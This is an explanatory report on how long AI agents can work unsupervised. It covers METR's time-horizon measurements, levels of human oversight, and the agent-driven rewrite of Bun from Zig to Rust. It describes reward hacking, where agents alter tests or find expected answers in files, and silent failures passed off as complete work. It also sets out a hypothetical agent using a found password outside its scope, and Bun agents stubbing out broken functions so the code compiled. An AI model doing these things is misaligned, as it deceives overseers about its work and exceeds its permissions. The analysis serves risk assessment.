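# How far AI agents can be left to do long tasks and whole jobs, and what their limits mean for deployment risk

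## What an AI agent is and what automating a job would require

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, acting, seeing the result and acting again until it stops. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The same model that answers one question at a time in a chatbot can, in an agent, open files, search the web, run programs and send messages, so a request such as "find out why the sales report is wrong" may lead to forty actions and a corrected spreadsheet. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from better answers to completed work. How much of that work a person can safely hand over depends on what the agent can do, whether it notices when it has failed, and whether it stays within its permissions.

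The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion to the 1970s, when computer scientists began to use the term, and finds that it persists among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which the model itself directs the process and picks the tools. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives a shorter definition, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The loose vocabulary causes practical problems for users. In a user study that Lassiter and Bent cite, some participants misjudged when they had to take over from the agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do.

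### The loop, the scaffold and the context window

A language model alone can only produce text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, carries out the actions that the text requests. The scaffold first sends the model instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model might reply with a request to run a database query. The scaffold runs the query, adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends that record back to the model, which produces the next request. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another request, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

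A test score therefore reflects the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. A poor scaffold can hide a model's ability, and this may have happened in APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work. Its scaffold offered 79 tools, many of them thin wrappers around common programming libraries. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspect that the models would have done better with the libraries themselves.

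At any moment, a model can take into account only what fits in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* describes as a "working memory". The window holds the instructions, the earlier actions and their results, and the reply in progress. As it fills, the model's recall of its contents gradually becomes less accurate. Anthropic attributes this partly to how the model relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other token. This makes *n*² pairs for *n* tokens, so ten times as much text makes a hundred times as many pairs.

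A task of several hours can easily produce more text than the model's context window holds. The scaffold can have the model summarise the record and start afresh from the summary, let it keep notes in a file and reread them, or pass parts of the work to other agents that return only a short report. When Anthropic's model Claude played the video game Pokémon, it kept maps and running tallies over thousands of steps and continued from these notes after its context was reset. However, a summary may leave out a detail that turns out to matter later.

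Chen and colleagues warn against confusing task length, context window size and memory that lasts between sessions. An agent with a small window can get through a very long task if its scaffold summarises well. Even a huge window does not guarantee that an agent will remember anything from earlier sessions.

### Verifiable tasks and judgment tasks

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This takes a great many scores, so developers favour work that a program can check, such as software, where tests quickly show whether code runs as it should. Barber and Denain, in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, call the practice environments for this training central to how leading developers build models, and cite a press report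 that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on them in one year. Developers build them particularly for coding and for operating a computer, according to Thoughtworks' *Agentic reinforcement learning environments* (2026). Many real tasks have no such check, and Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, discusses extending the training to them by using language models as judges and written marking schemes.

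A verifiable task is one whose result somebody can check quickly and mechanically, such as repairing a program that miscalculates tax. A judgment task, such as advising on whether to open shops in Poland, is one whose quality only an informed person can assess, often only later. It may take two years to find out whether the advice about Poland was good.

Marking is imperfect whether or not a task can be checked automatically. Automatic checks are fast and cheap, but Anthropic notes that they can reject good work. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Experts may disagree about whether a research report is even complete. A second language model can do the marking if people regularly compare its marks with their own. Agents are probably strongest where automatic checks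 exist, but their strengths are also easiest to demonstrate there, which is a reason to read any list of their successes with care.

### Steps, tasks, projects and jobs

For a data analyst at a chain of shops, a step might be a query that returns March's refunds for each shop. Chen and colleagues define a task as having a desired end state and a way to check whether somebody has reached it. An example is producing a spreadsheet of first-quarter refund rates whose totals agree with the accounts. A commissioned project is usually larger and has a client. The head of operations, for example, might pay for a report with charts and slides on why refunds have risen, and accept or reject the whole package. The job is the analyst's post, which has no end state.

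The small pieces of a job can all succeed and the larger task still fail. Forty queries that each run correctly still produce a wrong spreadsheet if two of them cover different months. Even if the spreadsheet is right, the client may send the report back because the slides contradict it.

The job also contains work that nobody ever hands over as a task. In an ordinary week the analyst

- hears from a manager that "refunds look off", and has to find out whether the manager wants an explanation, a forecast or a reason to close a shop;
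- has five requests and time for three, and postpones the one with the nearest deadline because she knows that nobody will read it before the holidays;
- remembers that one shop changed its tills last month and has recorded exchanges as refunds ever since, which no file mentions;
- discovers an error in figures she sent out last week, tells the people who used them, and answers for it.

Current tests cover only part of such a week. GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI drew from 44 occupations, resembles office work fairly closely in subject matter, and professionals need about seven hours for an average task. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, expert judges rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in 74% of comparisons. But the model gets complete instructions at the start and is given, or can look up, everything it needs. It has no client to question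 and does not have to consider a firm's policies or strategy. APEX-Agents deliberately adds some clutter, such as duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects. The best score on it was 30%, which is not directly comparable with the 74% on GDPval because the tasks and marking differ.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would change these jobs without fully automating them. People would do less of the execution themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers have begun to do. One objection to this forecast is that finding out what a manager wants is also a skill, which a better test could measure. They would probably agree, since they ask for tests of more complete work in its messy setting. Answering for errors is harder to test. An agent can report its own mistake, but an employer cannot discipline it and a customer cannot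 sue it, so some person or firm has to be responsible for what it did.

### Levels of oversight

Oversight means that a person reviews an agent's plans, actions or results and can stop or correct it. Engineers defined levels of human control over machines long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea machines, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example that shaped regulation and industry practice.

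*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. It illustrates all five with one request, from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code | Plans the work and approves every action |
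| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share | Edits the plan, does the rest, can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| 4. Approver | Plans and works alone until something blocks it | Supplies passwords, signs off on consequential actions |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the activity log, holds an emergency off-switch |

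A person who lets the agent work and reads only the final report is close to level 5, or at level 4 if the agent has to ask before taking certain actions.

The model and the tools are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's ability. A developer can let a program that can use only a calculator run unsupervised all day and make a far more capable agent ask before each action. An agent's ability still limits how far human involvement can be reduced. To find that limit, they propose a test that starts with no human involvement and adds more in each round until the agent reaches a required success rate.

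Asking people to approve an agent's work more often does not always make them review it more closely. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default setting of Claude Code, its programming agent, for most individual and team subscribers. Users had previously approved actions one at a time, but now an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change with Anthropic's own usage data: users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most single actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified. Still, the gap suggests that people review more critically when they judge a whole plan than when they face many small requests in a row.

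Users also loosen control as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an earlier Anthropic study. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

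### "I cannot do this" and "I may not do this"

At level 4, the agent contacts the user only when something blocks it. Feng and colleagues list several such blocks together: a failure the agent cannot get past, a password it does not have, and an action that needs the user's signature. In some of these cases the agent stops because it lacks the ability to continue, and in others because it lacks permission.

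Suppose an agent is preparing the analyst's refund report and cannot repair a damaged file for one shop. It should say so and leave the gap visible. If it fills the gap with an estimate and presents the report as complete, the result is a silent failure, meaning failed work that the agent hands over as finished. The agent's closing message does not protect against this. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

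Now suppose the agent could explain the refunds with data from the payroll system, and in an old document it finds a colleague's password that would give it access. The agent should stop simply because the payroll system is outside its authorised scope, which is the set of systems and actions that the person in charge has allowed.

More capable models should fail less often for lack of ability, but the same skill gives them more ways around restrictions on what they are allowed to do. Feng and colleagues describe a level 5 agent as one that keeps trying until it has solved or avoided whatever blocks it. Users want that persistence when a program crashes, but not when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. An instruction to ask before any consequential action helps only if the agent can tell which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues consider it an open question whether agents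 can do so.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Chen and colleagues find that a pass or fail result alone becomes less informative as tasks get longer, because it does not show which of several hundred actions went wrong. Researchers therefore draw on several kinds of evidence. The research organisation METR specialises in timed software tasks, which it uses to estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate. Time horizons let researchers compare models over several years, mostly on work that a machine can mark. Accounts of large programs that agents wrote almost alone show what is possible when good tests guide the work, but each describes a single case in which a person chose the goal. Planning experiments use artificial puzzles, in which researchers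 can lengthen the plan while keeping everything else the same and see what fails.

Trials in which an agent runs a small business for months test its memory and show the later effects of its early decisions, but such trials are few and luck affects the results. Tests on freelance projects cover all the work a client would pay for. Their main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects in which judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. It leaves out the conversation with the client before and after the work. Reports from research organisations that use agents every day come closest to a real job, but their numbers are small and some of the organisations are assessing their own products.

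Checking whether an agent recognises its own failures requires separate tests of calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The most direct evidence on whether agents stay within their permissions comes from incidents in which they went past their instructions. An incident report can describe in detail what an agent did when it had real access and met a real obstacle, but estimating how often this happens also requires counting the runs in which the agent stopped.

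## METR's timed software tasks

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI models can do on their own. Its best-known chart shows each leading model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives this as 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

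Twelve hours is longer than a programmer's working day, and people have drawn large conclusions from that. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors searching the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading. METR has about 30 staff and gets its money mainly from private philanthropies. The major AI companies give it computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help testing their models.

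### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people with relevant expertise as they work through tasks. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method, used tasks from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and 66 new, shorter tasks. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each comes with full instructions, and a program can score the result.

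A long task, in METR's sense, has parts that depend on one another. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, a typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system. Each repair exposes a new problem, which makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

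METR times contractors who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow worker raises METR's figure less. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

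Next, METR tries the model on a small practice set, chooses a scaffold for it and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts each task in a larger test set six times, within limits on time and text. The scaffold can affect the results. In January 2026 METR reported that it had moved from its own testing software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Most of the shifts across the five models tested were small enough to be noise, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in the old software.

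The last step is to fit a curve. For each model METR looks for the S-shaped logistic curve that best predicts success from the length of the task. It works with the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from eight hours to sixteen. The curve has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

where *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the time a person needs. The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR also reads off the length at which the same curve passes 80%. The logistic shape is a convenient description of the data and does not follow from any account of why agents fail; if an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task,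 success would fall along a different curve.

METR uses human completion times to measure a task's difficulty, though people often misread the result as the length of time an agent can keep going. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish or fail a 12-hour task in an hour or two.

### The curve for Claude Opus 4.6

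METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 70 minutes. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. The 50% horizon is about 10.3 times the 80% horizon, which is 3.36 doublings. Over that range, the odds of success fall from 4:1 (80%) to 1:1 (50%), a drop of ln 4, or 1.39, in log-odds. Dividing 1.39 by 3.36 gives *b* ≈ 0.41, so the odds of success shrink by about a third each time the task doubles in length.

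The following values are arithmetic from METR's two published points; METR itself did not publish them.

| Time a skilled person needs | Success that the curve implies |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The 20-second figure in the top row comes from a fitted curve, which can be badly wrong far from the data used to fit it, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is dependable only for jobs that short. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* sets out the model's actual results by task length, and in the middle range they were better than the curve. The model succeeded in 94% of attempts at tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours, where the curve implies between 81% and 91%. On the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, it succeeded 98% of the time. The mismatch probably arises because one curve with two adjustable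 numbers has to cover tasks lasting from seconds to days. Successes on some very long tasks flatten the curve, which then predicts too many failures on short ones.

Even so, the gap between 12 hours and 70 minutes matters to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success does not address reliability, and that agents still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks if the standard is 80% or 95%. METR replies, in part, that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. At that level, one faulty task in a hundred would be enough to spoil the result. METR also points out that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. That expectation about growth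 is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how long a task an employer can trust an agent with today.

METR finds that a 50% success rate reflects a mixture of tasks the agent always completes, tasks it never completes, and tasks on which its results vary. For example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on an earlier version of the suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and got varying results on the rest. Running the agent again helps only with tasks in this last group. Users could delegate the tasks GPT-5 always completes with some confidence if they could identify them in advance, but task length alone is not enough to do that.

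### From four minutes to sixteen hours

When METR introduced the measure, models already completed nearly all of the shortest tasks. Among longer tasks, the time humans needed strongly predicted which ones models would fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explained this by observing that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. The table gives the measurements since GPT-4. The confidence interval is the range of values METR considers compatible with its data.

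| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
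| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 release of its enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR later found a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep, and corrected it on 3 March. METR's note on the correction put the effect at up to 20% for recent models. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from February's 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose from 63 to 70 minutes, as one would expect when the curve becomes steeper.

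Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing depend on the starting date. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Over two years, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 13, and one of 89 days multiplies it by almost 300.

The choice of tasks affects the rate too. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it also revised 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had no fixed rule for selecting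 them, so it is hard to say which rate is better.

METR fits an exponential trend, which doubles at regular intervals. For models up to March 2025, this matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. A trend that eventually levels off looks just like an exponential at first, and METR sees no sign of levelling yet, so small differences in the data would produce very different predictions of the ceiling.

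### Too few long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the suite had too few tasks that the model could not do. METR needs tasks both within and beyond a model's ability to locate its limit. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability. He quotes David Rein of METR, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

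Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR timed people on five of them and used estimates for the other 26. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, weeks after its release. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*How to game the METR plot* similarly objects that, at the time of its analysis, only 14 tasks lay in the range of lengths that decided the leading models' scores, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of these tasks were machine-learning work or cybersecurity contests in which the player has to break into a system and find a hidden string. AI companies train their models for exactly those skills, for commercial reasons unrelated to METR. METR keeps some of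 its tasks private, which stops models from memorising the answers, but companies can still train on thousands of similar problems. The chart then shows progress in the skills that companies have worked hardest to improve.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat* proposes adding more tasks that are 16 hours to five days long. Once a model succeeds 94% of the time on tasks of up to an hour, its 98% success rate on four-minute tasks adds almost no information about its limit.

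In the meantime, others have extrapolated. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon has doubled with about every five-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general ability score for AI models. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates may be right, but they are weaker evidence than measurements because they assume that the old relation still holds for models beyond the range in which METR could check it.

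### When the agent cheats

Because a scoring program checks only what it was written to check, an agent can sometimes pass without doing what the task asks, for instance by altering the test or finding the expected answer in a file. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it in its runs with language models, with keyword searches and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

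Adjusting for cheating is a minor correction for most models in the chart, but it determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR assessed in June 2026. METR's estimate for that model ranges from 11 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how it scores the cheating, and METR does not consider the figures robust. The upper value is about 25 times the lower one, or 4.6 doublings, which would take more than a year even at the fastest rate of progress METR has measured.

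A run in which the agent cheated can arguably be counted as either a failure or a success. It is a failure for an employer who wanted the program repaired and got a doctored test. But counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The scarcity of long tasks makes this choice matter more, because a handful of disputed runs on the longest tasks can move the point at which the curve crosses 50%.

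Anyone deciding whether to deploy such an agent needs to know how often it cheats by handing over a wrong result that passes the check. A single time horizon doesn't show that rate, however METR scores the cheating.

### The November 2026 report

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is METR's attempt to get past the ceiling. It presents evidence on whether public models could speed up AI research and development. The new tests include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. They also include open-ended work that no program can mark, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

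Growth on verifiable tasks remained exponential, with a reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, the length of tasks would grow tenfold in a year. The reported doubling time is shorter than the seven months in METR's original chart, but it falls between METR's January estimates of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 131 days for the period since 2023. It is therefore not clear evidence that growth has sped up further. The comparison is also rough, because changing the tasks in January was enough to shift a doubling time by a fifth.

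METR also gave models two assignments that call for judgment. In the first, a model had to design a new evaluation, or test of an AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the proposal. METR designs evaluations itself, so the judges knew what a good answer would look like. Doing this well also takes skills that a test suite cannot capture, because the designer has to pick an ability worth measuring, foresee how a model might cheat, and avoid accidentally measuring a different ability.

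Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar means competent work, since a proposal may be competent even if nobody at METR would want to build it. But Newsroom America does not define the bar, and its account is second-hand. It also says the doubling time in METR's original chart was four months, but METR gave about seven. The improvement over the year is safer to rely on than the claim that no proposal was useful, because it is based on METR's own grades.

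In the second assignment, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Programming skill helps little here, and there is no code to run that would reveal a bad argument. Scoring arguments resembles a large part of research work, such as deciding which of several plausible explanations deserves a week of work.

Reinforcement learning's reliance on automatic scores may explain the gap between the two sorts of work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move towards more creative tests. The grades for evaluation design suggest that models are improving at judgment as well. METR cannot yet put a doubling time on that improvement, because nobody knows how far apart grades such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" are. Matt Putz,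 one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Another, deeper problem with a time horizon for judgment is that it would need a pass mark, so that METR could stop the clock when a person reaches it. A programmer has finished once a fault is repaired, but a researcher who designs an evaluation in three hours might have produced a better one in three weeks. The time a person takes is therefore of little use as a measure unless everyone agrees on what counts as good enough.

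### How far the human times can be trusted

Errors in the human times carry over into every horizon. METR computes its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs and refitting the curve. This accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but it treats the human time for each task as exact. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes these people as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which answers doubts about their competence but doesn't make them typical.

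ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in the human times. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed more than ten hours to finish. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

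Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that affects all tasks alike doesn't change the growth rate. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, and the ratio between last year's model and this year's stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that the public data cannot rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The human times for long tasks would then be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. This is one person's reanalysis, published on a discussion site, but its code is open to inspection and its result makes good sense.

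Another bias works in the opposite direction. The contractors don't know the code when they start a task, as a new employee or freelancer wouldn't, whereas many people work on code they already know. METR acknowledges that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need on familiar code. Naam cites an estimate that the gap may be as much as tenfold. If the gap were tenfold, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would correspond to little more than an hour of work by the program's usual maintainer. A company that would use the agent in place of a contractor can take METR's figure more or less at face value, but one that would use it in place of an experienced team should discount the figure heavily.

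### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR has never claimed that its tasks resemble a job. Witkin quotes from the list of systematic differences that METR published with the method:

- a program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and for value judgments;
- no task involves working with, or against, other agents;
- few tasks require the agent to be sparing with a limited resource;
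- very few tasks punish a mistake severely.

In most of METR's tasks, an agent can break something, notice, and try again, and only the final state is scored. This matters for deployment, where a customer would not accept a correct solution from an agent that deleted their database along the way.

Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. He is right that it can't be used to forecast employment, but his criticism casts more doubt on the level of ability the chart shows than on the trend. Models have plainly become much better at this kind of work. On the same kind of task, scored in much the same way, Opus 4.6's result was about 200 times GPT-4's, and none of the errors that ErnestScribbler examined is close to that large.

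METR's follow-up studies support the narrower objection. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original suite. They also scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically, since a maintainer might reject code that passes every test. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If the horizon is 12 hours for one kind of work, it could be a few minutes for another.

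OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 its agents had a 46% success rate on real research tasks estimated to take two to four hours, lower than their rate on METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret the difference. Part of it may come from the measurement rather than the agents, because real requests can be vague or impossible to fulfil, and the people estimating the hours know their own code.

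METR says on its measurements page that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. This is because its tasks assume a newcomer's knowledge, come from a few technical fields, and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. A program can also check a large piece of software if somebody has written thorough tests for it, even when the work would take a team of people months.

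## Large software projects built mostly by agents

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 50 agent workflows translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer in charge. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

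Sumner works for Anthropic, whose model did the work. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, Claude Code runs on it, and for much of the port Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that had not yet been released. He discloses these ties, and outsiders have confirmed parts of the result. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code. Prisma, a company that runs programs on Bun, reports that in a test of a known memory leak, the old version exceeded the test's memory limit, while the Rust version peaked at about an eighth of that limit. The figures for cost and human effort come from Sumner's own account.

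### How Sumner divided the work

Zig leaves it to the programmer to release each piece of memory once the program has finished with it. Bun had a long series of crashes and leaks because its code released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner wanted the same Bun in a safer language, so he asked for a mechanical translation and put off improvements until later. The work went in stages:

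1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. A further workflow worked out when the program could release the memory behind each data field.
2. Agents tried the method on three files.
3. They then translated all 1,448 files. None of the new code worked yet.
4. The compiler produced about 16,000 error messages, which became the agents' list of jobs.
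5. Once the program started, agents worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the port, which means that he made it part of Bun's main version.

At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change without its author's reasoning and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught a fault in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code passed a data channel to a library to close, then immediately freed the channel's memory. Because the library closes channels a moment later, it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

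Much of the port consisted of small problems that agents could solve in parallel, so its size, a year's work for three engineers, is not comparable with METR's time horizons, though it is far longer than any METR has measured. The hardest errors came from circular dependencies in the code, and Sumner needed two extra workflows to resolve them.

### What the engineer did

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and changing their instructions. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a copy of the code began disrupting one another's work with commands that set aside or discard unfinished changes, so he banned those commands. Later, when he told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds,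 so he had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. A few hours later both problems had stopped.

In each case he corrected the process that produced the code and left the agents to redo the code. The change added about a million lines, too many for one person to read. He compared many passages with the Zig original, checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and confirmed before merging that the tests were running and not being skipped. This took someone who knew Bun well, and he had written its first version.

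The model's work before the merge would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per line of the original code. The figure excludes Sumner's time, the test machines and everything after the merge.

### What broke afterwards

In July, Sumner counted 19 known regressions (faults that the old version did not have) and said Bun's team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, an action placed inside a Zig assertion, which checks that some condition holds, always runs. The Rust check that the agents used is left out of the version users receive, along with any action inside it. As a result, a feature that refreshes a web page while its developer edits it worked in Bun's debugging version but failed for some users.

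Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 and left a comment that the proper value, 2,048, would be set in a later phase, but it never was. The port still passed more than a million automated checks, presumably because none of them loaded enough files to cause a crash. Bun crashed on some real projects that loaded more.

*Bun 1.4* (2026), the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. By July the team had run 11 rounds of automated security review on the code and begun feeding it machine-generated input around the clock to find crashes. The port also brought benefits, and Sumner lists 128 older bugs that version 1.4 fixes. Two weeks after that release, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed another 202 issues. Some of these may come from the port and others may be much older, so 19 should be treated as an early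 count.

### What a port has that ordinary development lacks

Almost every question about what a port should do can be settled by checking the working original. The port at first crashed on certain texts with an odd number of bytes, but the Zig code showed the right behavior even for this obscure case. Ordinary development instead starts from a request such as "customers want to share their reports", and somebody still has to decide who may see which reports. Customers may also dislike a feature that does exactly what was requested.

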